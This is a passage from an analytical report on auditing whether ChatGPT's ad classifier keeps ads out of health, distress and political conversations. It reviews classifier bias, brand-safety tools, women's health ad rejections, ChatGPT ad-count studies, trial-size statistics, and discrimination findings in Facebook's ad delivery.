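Researchers first documented uneven errors within English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In 2021, another team found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it scored affectionate mockery as abuse.

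Newer systems still have some of these faults. The smallest guard model in Sabadin and colleagues' test flagged 52% of harmless statements in which people used a slur for their own group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score candidate answers during an assistant's training. Their scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a related finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named the group but negative ones when only the dialect implied it.

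None of these tests measured whether a model recognises distress in a dialect. A moderation system that flags too many posts in one dialect silences people, whereas an ad-placement classifier with that fault only shows them fewer ads. The classifier's more serious error is to miss distress that a group expresses in its own way.

Peart and colleagues review evidence that groups express distress differently. In a US national survey, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When researchers counted these alongside the standard symptoms of depression, 33.3% of men and 30.6% of women met the criteria, a difference that could be due to chance. A classifier trained to detect sadness and hopelessness would tend to miss depressed men, who would then see more ads in sensitive conversations. In one South Indian community, women often expressed distress through bodily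 complaints, which a classifier might label as general health questions.

An operator can find gaps in recall between groups only by measuring each group separately, which requires some information about who belongs to which group. An uneven miss rate might also be illegal under discrimination law, which courts have applied to ad delivery but so far not to ad placement in chats.

### Brand-safety tools

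Keyword blocklists, which advertisers use to keep their ads off upsetting news stories, are cheap and fast, but they don't account for context. A list containing "breast" can block an article about progress in cancer research. A tool for choosing social media influencers gave lower "family friendly" ratings to people who used words such as "queer" and "gay", which penalised LGBTQ creators for describing themselves. CHEQ, an ad-security company, estimated that excessive keyword blocking cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, compared with the $12 billion they earned from digital ads.

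Vendors of brand-safety tools now offer AI models that are meant to interpret the whole page. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of three large vendors, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle. The researchers collected ratings for 3,219 articles from news sites that include them in the code of their pages. They found that 44% of the articles had been rated unsafe by at least one vendor.

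Of the articles each vendor rated, IAS judged 54% unsafe, DoubleVerify about 35% and Oracle 22%. When two vendors rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time, and all three agreed on only 58% of the 89 articles they had all rated. The vendors disagreed partly because they use different lists of unsafe subjects (IAS has 29 categories and Oracle has ten), but they also disagreed within the same category. When at least one vendor marked an article as hate speech, for instance, another that had checked for it disagreed 87% of the time.

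Some ratings are hard to defend. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung phones high risk for drugs, and Oracle filed a *New Yorker* article on Black identity under crime. The researchers did not label the articles themselves, so the study measures how much the classifiers disagree, but not what share of unsafe articles each one catches. The disagreement suggests that two competent classifiers applying OpenAI's similar list of brand-unsafe contexts could block ads in quite different conversations.

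These tools also let through pages that look easy to block. In 2024 the watchdog Adalytics published *"AI" brand safety technology*, a report on ads for well-known brands that appeared on racist and sexually explicit pages. According to Digiday's *New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*, hundreds of brands were affected, and many of the ads contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS. AdExchanger reported that IAS had rated some of these pages safe even though their web addresses contained a racial slur that a simple blocklist would have caught.

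Digiday's *AI Briefing* notes that both vendors criticised the report's method. They had some grounds. Both companies also sell measurement, so their code in an ad does not prove that the advertiser had paid them to block anything, and Adalytics collected examples without estimating how often the tools fail. These objections do not explain the pages that IAS itself had rated safe.

In February 2025 Adalytics reported ads on an image-sharing site that hosted pornography and, potentially, images of child sexual abuse. It came across the first case while studying something else, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring*. DoubleVerify condemned the content in its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) and extended its monitoring later that month.

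The operator of an assistant has a clear advantage over these vendors because it already has the full text of every conversation, while they have to assess an enormous number of pages on other companies' sites. However, misplaced ads are harder for outsiders to find in an assistant. Adalytics could inspect public pages and the code of the ads on them, but nobody outside OpenAI can look through private chats.

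### Rejected ads for women's health

Meta's review of ads shows that a classifier can also mistake health products for adult products. In January 2022 the Center for Intimacy Justice, a non-profit, reported on 60 businesses that offered products for menopause, pelvic pain, fertility and similar needs. According to MM+M, Facebook had rejected ads from all of them and had suspended about half of their accounts at some point. Facebook most often cited its policy on adult products and services, the organisation's founder told Marketing Brew (2022).

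The Hustle's *Why are women's health ads getting rejected?* lists ads for breastfeeding workshops and pelvic floor strengthening devices among those rejected, while Meta allowed ads for erectile dysfunction. AdExchanger describes a breast cancer screening ad that Meta rejected even though it showed only a woman's back. Rewording an ad does not always help. MediaPost's *Midi Health Takes On Meta Over Rejected Women's Sexual Health Ads* reports that Meta rejected a telehealth company's ad for using "s*x", because advertisers may not disguise words. The company says Meta would have rejected the full word too.

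The problem continued after 2022 and extended beyond Meta. In a later survey by the same organisation, 63% of 159 women's health groups and businesses said Meta had removed their content, Thomas (2025) reports for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Google had rejected ads from nearly 70%, according to Context. Businesses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the published figures do not show how many ads each had submitted, so the surveys cannot give an error rate. They do show that errors were common and that, in most cases, a system or a reviewer mistook words about women's bodies for sexual content.

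These mistakes in applying advertiser rules lost the businesses customers. In a placement classifier, the same mistake would only remove ads from some chats about breastfeeding. But it could mislead the operator into thinking the classifier was good at recognising women's health when it was only recognising a few words. A woman who described the same problem without those words would still see ads.

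### Harmful content and vulnerable people

People who post hate or sell drugs try to evade moderation classifiers by misspelling words and inventing codes, and political advertisers in Hungary used a cartoon fox to evade Meta's ban. Nobody has much reason to evade a placement classifier. A man who tells ChatGPT that his wife has died wants it to understand him and gains nothing by hiding her death from the ad system. An advertiser might profit if the classifier missed his grief, but it doesn't write his messages. Tests full of disguised content therefore make a placement classifier's task look harder than it is.

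The operator can also tolerate many more wrongful blocks than a social network, which would lose users if it deleted harmless posts as often as PolyGuard flagged harmless statements. Moderators often set high thresholds because deleting a post is a serious step. Part of their low recall comes from these thresholds, and a placement operator can set lower ones.

Placing ads is harder than moderating content in another respect. Harmful content is usually in the text, but vulnerability belongs to the writer, and the text may hardly mention it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child not to tell her mother about a chat, which is sinister from an unknown adult but innocent from a brother planning a surprise present. Similarly, a student with an empty fridge could ask the question about pasta and an egg in the same words as a mother who cannot afford food until Friday.

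A classifier can sometimes tell them apart by using the rest of the conversation or the assistant's memory of earlier ones. When neither helps, no classifier can do it, and lowering the threshold would help the mother only if it removed ads from recipe requests in general.

When the signs are present, people can use them fairly consistently. Two of the support workers in Peart and colleagues' study independently chose the same response in 15 of 18 cases. Claude Opus 5 suggested support in 99% of the conversations with scattered remarks, and an operator with a model of that quality could probably catch most such users. But the operator would have to run the model on every turn of every free conversation and get an answer before the ad was due. A much smaller model would be cheaper and faster, but in the English test of implicit hate, the smallest Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the statements, while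 the larger version missed 9%.

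## What tests of ChatGPT ads have found

Tests of moderation systems are only indirect evidence about ads. Several marketing companies, a journalist and a team of researchers have tested ChatGPT directly by sending it prompts and counting the ads that appeared. Most of the prompts were about shopping, and none of the testers has reported how often an ad appears when someone describes an illness or distress.

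### Ads on healthcare and political prompts

On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States, about 2,500 on each of twenty subjects. Ads appeared on 25.94% of them, according to Deda's write-up for the company, including 28.69% of healthcare prompts and 28.76% of news and politics prompts. SE Ranking had found ads on 2.64% of healthcare queries and 6.8% of news and politics queries in Google's AI Mode.

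These figures do not show that OpenAI's exclusion of health and politics had failed. The prompts were commercial queries, and since April OpenAI's policy had allowed ads beside health questions that don't disclose a sensitive condition, such as which dental plan covers braces. SE Ranking did not publish its list of prompts, as Search Engine Journal points out, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the healthcare prompts described a person's illness. Many of the news and politics prompts asked about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, such as "star ledger newspaper subscription", and OpenAI's rules allow ads below those.

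The healthcare rate was slightly above the average for all twenty subjects. It would probably be lower if the placement classifier were blocking ads on a large share of commercial health queries, so OpenAI seems to lose little ad revenue from the exclusion where people are shopping for health products. Ads were rarer on finance (15.21%) and relationships (12.76%), but we can't tell from ad counts whether the classifier blocked them or few advertisers wanted the space.

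Search Engine Journal also doubts the comparison with AI Mode, because SE Ranking collected the two sets of results 23 days apart and chose keywords to trigger text ads in Google. Those keywords should have raised Google's rate, though, so they do not explain why AI Mode showed so few healthcare ads. Deda more plausibly suggests that Google has had over two decades to build restrictions around sensitive subjects. Across all subjects, AI Mode's ad rate was 29.45%, slightly higher than ChatGPT's.

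### Off-topic ads

SE Ranking also measured how well the ads fitted the prompts. It turned each prompt, ad and answer into an embedding and calculated how similar they were. It then paired the ads with random prompts, and counted an ad as off-topic if it was no more similar to its own prompt than ads typically were to the random ones.

By this measure, 14.35% of the ads were off-topic. The share was 2.6% for pets and 5% for healthcare, but 51.1% for relationships and 54.2% for news and politics. The question about a *Star-Ledger* subscription brought up an ad for a Texas electricity company. The leading advertiser in news and politics was Stannp, which sends direct mail for businesses. Deda suspects the system connected it with newspapers through ideas such as "mail" and "subscription".

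A system that offers a mailing service to someone who wants a newspaper is matching words without identifying the user's purpose. An ad placement classifier with the same weakness would apply OpenAI's rules for politics and health poorly, because those rules depend on the user's purpose and situation.

But the classifier may be a different model from the ones that match ads, and a bad match could have other causes. For example, the system may have had no better ad to show. An ad chosen from a user's earlier chats would also count as off-topic, because SE Ranking compared each ad only with the current exchange. The low figure for healthcare is in one respect more worrying, because it suggests that when the classifier misses a conversation about illness, any ad that appears is likely to be about health.

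Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) rated how well ads fit, from 1 to 5, on prompts that the marketing agency tracks for its clients. Over about two weeks in July, the share of ads with no meaningful connection to the answer fell from 22% to 4%, which Seer took as a sign of improvement. But the share clearly on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%, and the average score dropped from 3.39 to 3.29. By the end, most ads were only loosely related to the subject.

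### The audit of 91 accounts

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit, on 5 August 2026. They used 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial or ethnic make-up. According to Communicate, the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, fewer than three per hundred conversations, from 191 advertisers.

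Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads, with an odds ratio of 0.98 for every $1,000 of median household income. This means that each extra $1,000 multiplies the odds of seeing an ad (the chance of seeing one divided by the chance of not seeing one) by 0.98. The effect compounds, so an extra $50,000 reduces the odds to 0.98^50, or about 36%, of what they were. If an account from a poorer neighbourhood saw ads in 4% of its conversations, a similar account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would see them in about 1.5%. Because any odds ratio between 0.975 and 0.985 rounds to 0.98, the 36% figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47%.

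The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small to be conclusive. Although the study included 127,000 conversations, income and race varied only between accounts, so both comparisons depend on 91 accounts. The researchers also cannot say why poorer accounts saw more ads, which may affect the finding's legal weight. The cause could be advertisers' targeting or the value the system assigns to different audiences.

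Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) present *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* as a study of who sees ads. Communicate reports no separate result for prompts about health, distress or politics, so the published figures neither support nor undermine OpenAI's promise. In those figures, poorer users see more ads overall. Even if the classifier misses rich and poor users' sensitive conversations equally often, poorer users will therefore see more ads in them.

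### Why the counts differ

For WIRED's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, a reporter used the mobile app in March to ask questions loosely based on what OpenAI says people use ChatGPT for. The ads matched the topic of the latest question. For example, a question about the gig economy brought up an ad for driving with Uber. If the questions had closely matched real use, 25 to 50 of the 500 would have been about health, but WIRED does not report what appeared below the health questions.

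For *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, the marketing company Evertune ran almost 4,000 different prompts a day for four weeks. It found that prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300" drew ads much more often than questions about a product's qualities, such as which car is most comfortable.

| Count | Conversations tested | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 335 prompts, repeated across 91 accounts | 2.8% |
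| Evertune, first count | Prompts on many consumer subjects | 1 in 8 |
| WIRED | 500 everyday questions | About 1 in 5 |
| Deda | 50,006 commercial prompts | 26% |
| Southern | Video gaming chats of US desktop users | 47% |
| Evertune, later count | Prompts worded like a shopper's | 72% |
| Seer Interactive | Prompts tracked for the agency's clients | 77% |

(The first rate is the number of ads divided by the number of conversations.)

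The rates differ partly because the tests ran on different dates and OpenAI was adding advertisers all year. Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of prompts. Seer's clients include many sellers of business software, and only 4.4% of the ads it saw were for healthcare. Counts can also be wrong, as when Seer first reported a rate of 7.1% for 9 June and later corrected it to 38%.

None of these rates is a reliable estimate of how often ads appear in ordinary use, let alone in sensitive conversations. Newer counts are also limited to shopping. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers holiday data for five shopping categories.

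### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test that counts the ads ChatGPT shows in sensitive conversations. The Capitol Forum ran such a test on DeepAI, but it used only 52 prompts, and DeepAI is a different service with its own ads. Jazlan and colleagues also used a sensitive prompt but recorded trackers, not ads.

One reason may be that the companies with the tools for such a test mostly sell their data to advertisers, who want to know where ads appear and have little use for a list of places where they don't.

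*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* is a precedent for auditing ads in ChatGPT. It describes a test of Facebook's and Google's political ad rules, for which researchers built software that wrote the 477 test ads and coordinated the volunteers who posted them. The number of volunteers limited the size of the study. An audit of ChatGPT would need far more trials, but it would not require buying ads.

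### How to test for misses

Testers can see whether an ad appeared, but not why. If a user writes about his depression and no ad follows, the classifier may have caught the conversation, or the auction may have had no suitable ad. AdExchanger reported that many eligible users saw no ads in the first weeks after ads launched. A tester with one of those accounts would have found no ads in sensitive conversations, whether or not the classifier worked.

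Each sensitive conversation therefore needs to be paired with an ordinary one that differs from it as little as possible. The mattress shopper who has been awake at four most nights since her husband left could be paired with one who has been awake at four because of noisy neighbours. For politics, one user could ask for a leaflet for a school fair and the other for one for a council candidate. If ads appear in the ordinary conversations but not in the sensitive ones, the rule is probably working.

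The auditor should report clear and disputed cases separately, since an ad in a disputed case may show only that OpenAI and the auditor read the policy differently. Public ratings can help clarify the policy's vaguest term, a "sensitive" health condition. In a pretest for *LLMs for health* (2026), 44 people rated 24 conditions by severity and by how sensitive they were to discuss. They generally rated psychological conditions as more sensitive than physical ones. An auditor could use ratings like these to test whether ads appear more often for less sensitive conditions of similar severity.

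The scripts should also be worded the way real users write. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, uses 175 health queries, such as "can i use zofran and bisacodyl together", and 257 political ones. Its queries are a good model for wording, but many are general questions, and OpenAI now allows ads next to those. An auditor who used the whole set would count permitted ads as ones OpenAI failed to block.

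Single prompts would test the classifier only on the easiest cases. Some scripts should run to twenty turns or more, with the user disclosing the sensitive topic early in some and late in others, and the auditor should record what appears under every reply. If the user first mentions her biopsy in the ninth message, an ad under the second reply is not a miss, but an ad under the ninth is, and one under the twelfth probably is too, even if she has gone back to asking about mattresses. ChatGPT's replies will vary slightly between runs, so the user's scripted messages have to make sense whatever it replies.

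OpenAI can use memory and recent chats to choose ads, so earlier runs on an account can affect the ads shown in later ones. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* describes a change that makes this easier to avoid, since testers can now start without any history. But logged-out runs cannot show whether telling ChatGPT about an illness in March affects the ads someone sees when she asks about holidays in November. Testing that requires accounts with scripted chat histories, and the matched sensitive and ordinary conversations need separate accounts.

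The test also has to cover languages other than English. In Writesonic's (2026) running index of ChatGPT ads, updated on 30 November, the United States accounted for 74.2% of classified ads, down from 79.7% a week earlier, while Türkiye's share rose from 0.8% to 3.7%. Some of that movement may come from changes in what Writesonic collects. Still, ads are now running in Türkiye, so a classifier that fails in Turkish could let them into sensitive conversations. Native speakers should write the scripts from scratch, since translations would carry over English ways of describing distress. Each language also needs its own matching scripts on ordinary topics, because where few advertisers are buying, the absence of an ad is weak evidence that the classifier worked.

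### How many trials

Suppose that ads appear in a share p of sensitive conversations. The chance that n independent trials all stay free of ads is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 independent test conversations produce no ads, the statistical rule of three lets the auditor say with 95% confidence that ads appear in fewer than 0.1% of such conversations.

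The classifier's miss rate could be higher than that, since many conversations it clears carry no ad anyway. The auditor estimates the miss rate by dividing the ad rate in the sensitive conversations by the ad rate in their ordinary twins. If 5 in 1,000 sensitive conversations carry an ad and 200 in 1,000 ordinary ones do, the classifier misses about 2.5% of sensitive conversations. This assumes that the sensitive conversations it clears carry ads as often as their twins.

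The next table applies the same division to a test in which no ads appear, using three of the ad rates from the counts.

| Ad rate in the ordinary twins | Highest plausible miss rate after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to put the miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.14% | 4,200 |
| 26% | 0.39% | 11,600 |
| 2.8% | 3.5% | 106,000 |

An auditor can therefore save a lot of work by writing scripts that attract ads, such as one in which a user in distress is also looking to buy something for under $300. The result would apply only to such conversations, where failing to detect a sensitive topic is most likely to lead to an ad.

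A much smaller test could still expose a poor classifier. If the classifier catches 95% of sensitive conversations, and ads appear in one in five of the conversations it clears, then ads would appear in 1% of sensitive conversations. A test of 300 sensitive conversations would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one ad. A newspaper could run that test in a few days. One clear ad in a conversation where the user disclosed having cancer would disprove OpenAI's absolute promise, though it would reveal little about how often this happens.

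Six ads in 3,000 trials would suggest a rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.44%. Even if a test finds no ads, many could still appear at ChatGPT's scale. In the earlier example of 5 million sensitive conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 5,000 ads a day.

All these calculations assume independent trials, and 3,000 runs of one script are not independent. If the classifier recognises that script once, it will probably recognise it every time. Repeats are still useful because ads rotate. The same prompt can bring an ad in one session and none in the next, so a single run can show no ad even when the classifier has missed the script.

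Suppose the classifier always treats a given script the same way, and a script it clears shows an ad in 20% of runs. A missed script, meaning a sensitive one that the classifier wrongly clears, then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of showing at least one ad in five runs. If 600 scripts run five times each without an ad, the share of missed scripts is probably below 0.74%. If 3,000 different scripts run once each without an ad, the share is probably below 0.5%, so the same number of runs gives a lower limit when spread over more scripts. Repeated runs are still useful because writing scripts takes longer than running them. Running all 3,000 scripts five times without an ad would lower the limit to 0.15%.

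A limit for each language requires the full number of trials in that language. Testing ten languages with 3,000 sensitive trials each would take 30,000 sensitive trials, plus the matching ordinary trials.

### Real conversations and the operator's logs

Invented scripts contain only the kinds of distress their writers thought of, but panels of real users can reveal others. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, draws its ad data from panel members' conversations, according to Martechvibe's *Similarweb Launches AI Ads Intelligence for ChatGPT and Google AI*. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* uses the company's tracking to compare how often ads appeared in five countries between April and June. With the panel members' consent, researchers could pick out the sensitive conversations and count the ads in them. If 5% of conversations are sensitive, researchers would need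 about 60,000 conversations to find 3,000 sensitive ones. People who let a company record their chats may also have their most painful conversations elsewhere.

Neither method can show why an ad failed to appear. OpenAI could find out from its logs if they record the classifier's score at each turn and whether the system then blocked the ads, ran out of time or found no bidder. It could also see how many ordinary conversations the classifier wrongly blocks, which an outsider can hardly distinguish from conversations that attracted no advertisers. Because the logs cover the true mix of conversations, OpenAI could weight its miss rate by what people actually discuss. An auditor has to guess how common each script is.

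Logs don't show which sensitive conversations the classifier missed, however, because they record any conversation with a low score as ordinary. To find the misses, OpenAI would have to have people or a stronger model read a random sample of the conversations it cleared for ads. In the earlier example, the classifier cleared 93.35 million conversations a day, of which 250,000 were sensitive, so reviewers who read 10,000 of them would find about 27 misses. They would find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook sensitive conversations that scored far below it, such as those written in a private code like the one of shapes and colours that a user of the chatbot Ash invented.

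## What discrimination cases in ad delivery show

American civil-rights law forbids discrimination in housing, employment and credit, including in who sees ads for homes, jobs and loans. Since 2016, Facebook has removed many of the tools that let advertisers select people by race or sex. Researchers then found that its ads still reached men and women, or Black and white users, very unequally. An operator that closes a topic to ads could have a similar problem if the topic still affects which ads people see in other conversations.

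### Bans on targeting

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica ran housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook then banned some targeting options for housing ads. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination through optimization* that advertisers could still get the same result with many of the remaining options.

Facebook went further in a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups. It stopped advertisers from targeting ads for housing, jobs and credit by age, gender or ZIP code, and blocked other targeting options that appeared to relate to protected groups. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also charged Facebook that year with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. HUD suspected that the platform's own delivery system discriminated, regardless of what the advertiser chose. Facebook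 replied that HUD had "no evidence" of this.

For housing, job and credit ads, the settlement also led Facebook to replace Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, looked for similar people without using age, gender or ZIP code. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools and found that demographic bias persisted. Ordinary interests can act as proxies for sex, so a list of mostly women can still produce an audience of mostly women.

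### Skew that no advertiser asked for

Ali and colleagues tested HUD's suspicion by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, none of which they targeted by race or sex.

Ali and colleagues first looked for market effects. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, so an ad with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for those users. They ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest.

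The researchers then kept the budget, timing and target audience the same and changed only the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female. Both ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so market effects could not explain the difference.

Users might have caused the difference in delivery by clicking on one ad more than the other. To rule this out, the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but Facebook's software could still process the image. They aimed these ads at all American users. The audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden pictures that would stereotypically interest men, and about 45% men for ads with hidden pictures that would stereotypically interest women. People could not see any difference between the ads, so Facebook's system must have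 used the image data to predict who would be interested.

The same thing happened with ads for real jobs and housing. The audience for lumber industry job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Audiences for the housing ads ranged from 51% to 72% Black. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then checked Facebook's report of where each ad appeared.

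Facebook could respond to these results by arguing that more men than women may be qualified for lumber work, or want it, and that its system may only have reflected that difference.

### Jobs and colleges in matched pairs

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising jobs in pairs. The two jobs in each pair required similar skills, but one employer or industry had far more women than the other. They ran both ads at the same time, to the same audience, on Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated each test on three audiences.

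| Pair of jobs | Share of women in practice | Facebook tests with significant skew | LinkedIn tests with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver for Domino's or Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer at Nvidia or Netflix | 19% of all staff and 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales at a car dealer or a jeweller | 17.9% and 62% across each industry | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

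Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, although the two delivery jobs probably require the same qualifications. The other pairs of ads also differed in line with the existing gender imbalance, and qualifications cannot explain these differences. Women may be more interested in Instacart, but the researchers argue that the law may not accept predicted interest as a reason for showing fewer women an ad for a job they could do.

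LinkedIn's one significant result only just passed the threshold. Nine tests at 95% confidence have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this result may be due to chance. The LinkedIn samples were also fairly small, so a slight skew could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a large platform was delivering job ads without the strong skew found on Facebook, which suggests that automated delivery does not have to produce such skew.

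Part of the skew came from what the advertiser had asked for. The gaps shrank when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to apply. But for every pair, the gaps remained significant in at least two of the three tests.

Three years later, the same researchers used this design to test college ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They paired for-profit colleges, where 25% of students are Black, with public colleges, where 14% are. All the colleges offered online degrees and admitted at least about half of their applicants. When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, Facebook showed the for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five.

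The skew grew when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, which often showed students' faces. For Strayer University and Colorado State, the gap in the share of Black users rose from 7 percentage points in one neutral test to 11 with these pictures. Students at for-profit colleges tend to earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere, so people can be harmed both by seeing more of these ads and by seeing fewer ads for the alternatives.

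### The Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department took up HUD's case and sued Meta in June 2022, and Meta settled within days. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to change how its system delivers housing ads, which none of the earlier measures had required.

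The result was the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ad views in that audience, which is the eligible ratio. It then calculates each group's share of the views of this one ad, the delivery ratio. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

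variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women account for 52% of all ad views among people eligible to see an ad for a flat in Columbus, but only 40% of the views of that ad. Men account for the other 48% and 60%, respectively. Both differences are 12 percentage points, so the variance is 12%. To remove the variance, Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's views from men to women.

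To narrow the gap, the system changes the bids that Meta places for the advertiser. Meta scores an ad in each auction by multiplying the bid by the user's predicted chance of responding and adding a figure for the ad's quality. With a bid of $10, a quality figure of 0.05 and a predicted chance of 2%, the ad scores 0.25. For a user with a predicted chance of 1%, it scores only 0.15 and may lose. Doubling the bid for that user would bring the score back to 0.25. (The prices and chances are invented.)

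Meta's model decides whether to raise or lower a bid using the latest measurement of the ad's variance and an embedding that summarises the user. It does not receive the user's sex or race, so Meta is relying on proxies to correct a skew that proxies probably helped to create. Meta still needs to know the make-up of the whole audience, so it takes sex from people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

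In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% in 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% in 81%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's figures. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, and neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what has happened to the system since then.

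### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. The ads were actually for things such as golf, hair products and universities, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This comparison slightly favors Meta, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios from ads that the system had already adjusted. But the change also appears in the raw figures. The hair ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

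When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black. They tested only one ad, on three audiences for each label, but the result suggests that Meta's voluntary version is much weaker than the one it had to provide for housing.

The correction also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, and the settlement does not prevent it. They got better results by splitting the budget equally between groups and running a separate campaign for each, so the loss came from Meta's method rather than the goal itself.

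The targets have two further gaps. First, they count views instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. Second, they count small and large campaigns equally. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allow this but not that Meta does it.

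### Rulings and lawsuits since 2025

The settlement did not cover education, and a civil-rights group, the Equal Rights Center, has since sued Meta over education ads. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), filed in Washington, D.C., alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. The Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the group, says the court refused in July 2025 to dismiss the case, which rests on the city's human rights and consumer protection laws.

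Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. Courts normally assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so this is not a finding that Meta discriminated. Brody argues that state laws like these matter more now that the federal government is retreating from civil-rights enforcement.

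In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in several countries and found that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Complaints based on these tests led to two decisions. In one, in February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads. Indirect discrimination means that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, the institute relied on Dutch equal treatment law, which is based on European law.

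The Dutch institute said Meta had failed to show that its algorithm does not discriminate, according to the television station KVIA. This leaves the company to explain how its algorithm delivers ads, which makes sense because outsiders can measure who saw an ad but can't tell why.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither watchdog's decision is legally binding, but a court could take either into account.

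### From a removed option to an excluded topic

The argument from Facebook's history to exclusion zones has five steps:

1. Information about a sensitive category, such as sex, is also present in other data.
2. A delivery system that predicts who will respond to an ad learns to use those data.
3. Removing the category from the advertiser's controls therefore does not remove it from the outcome.
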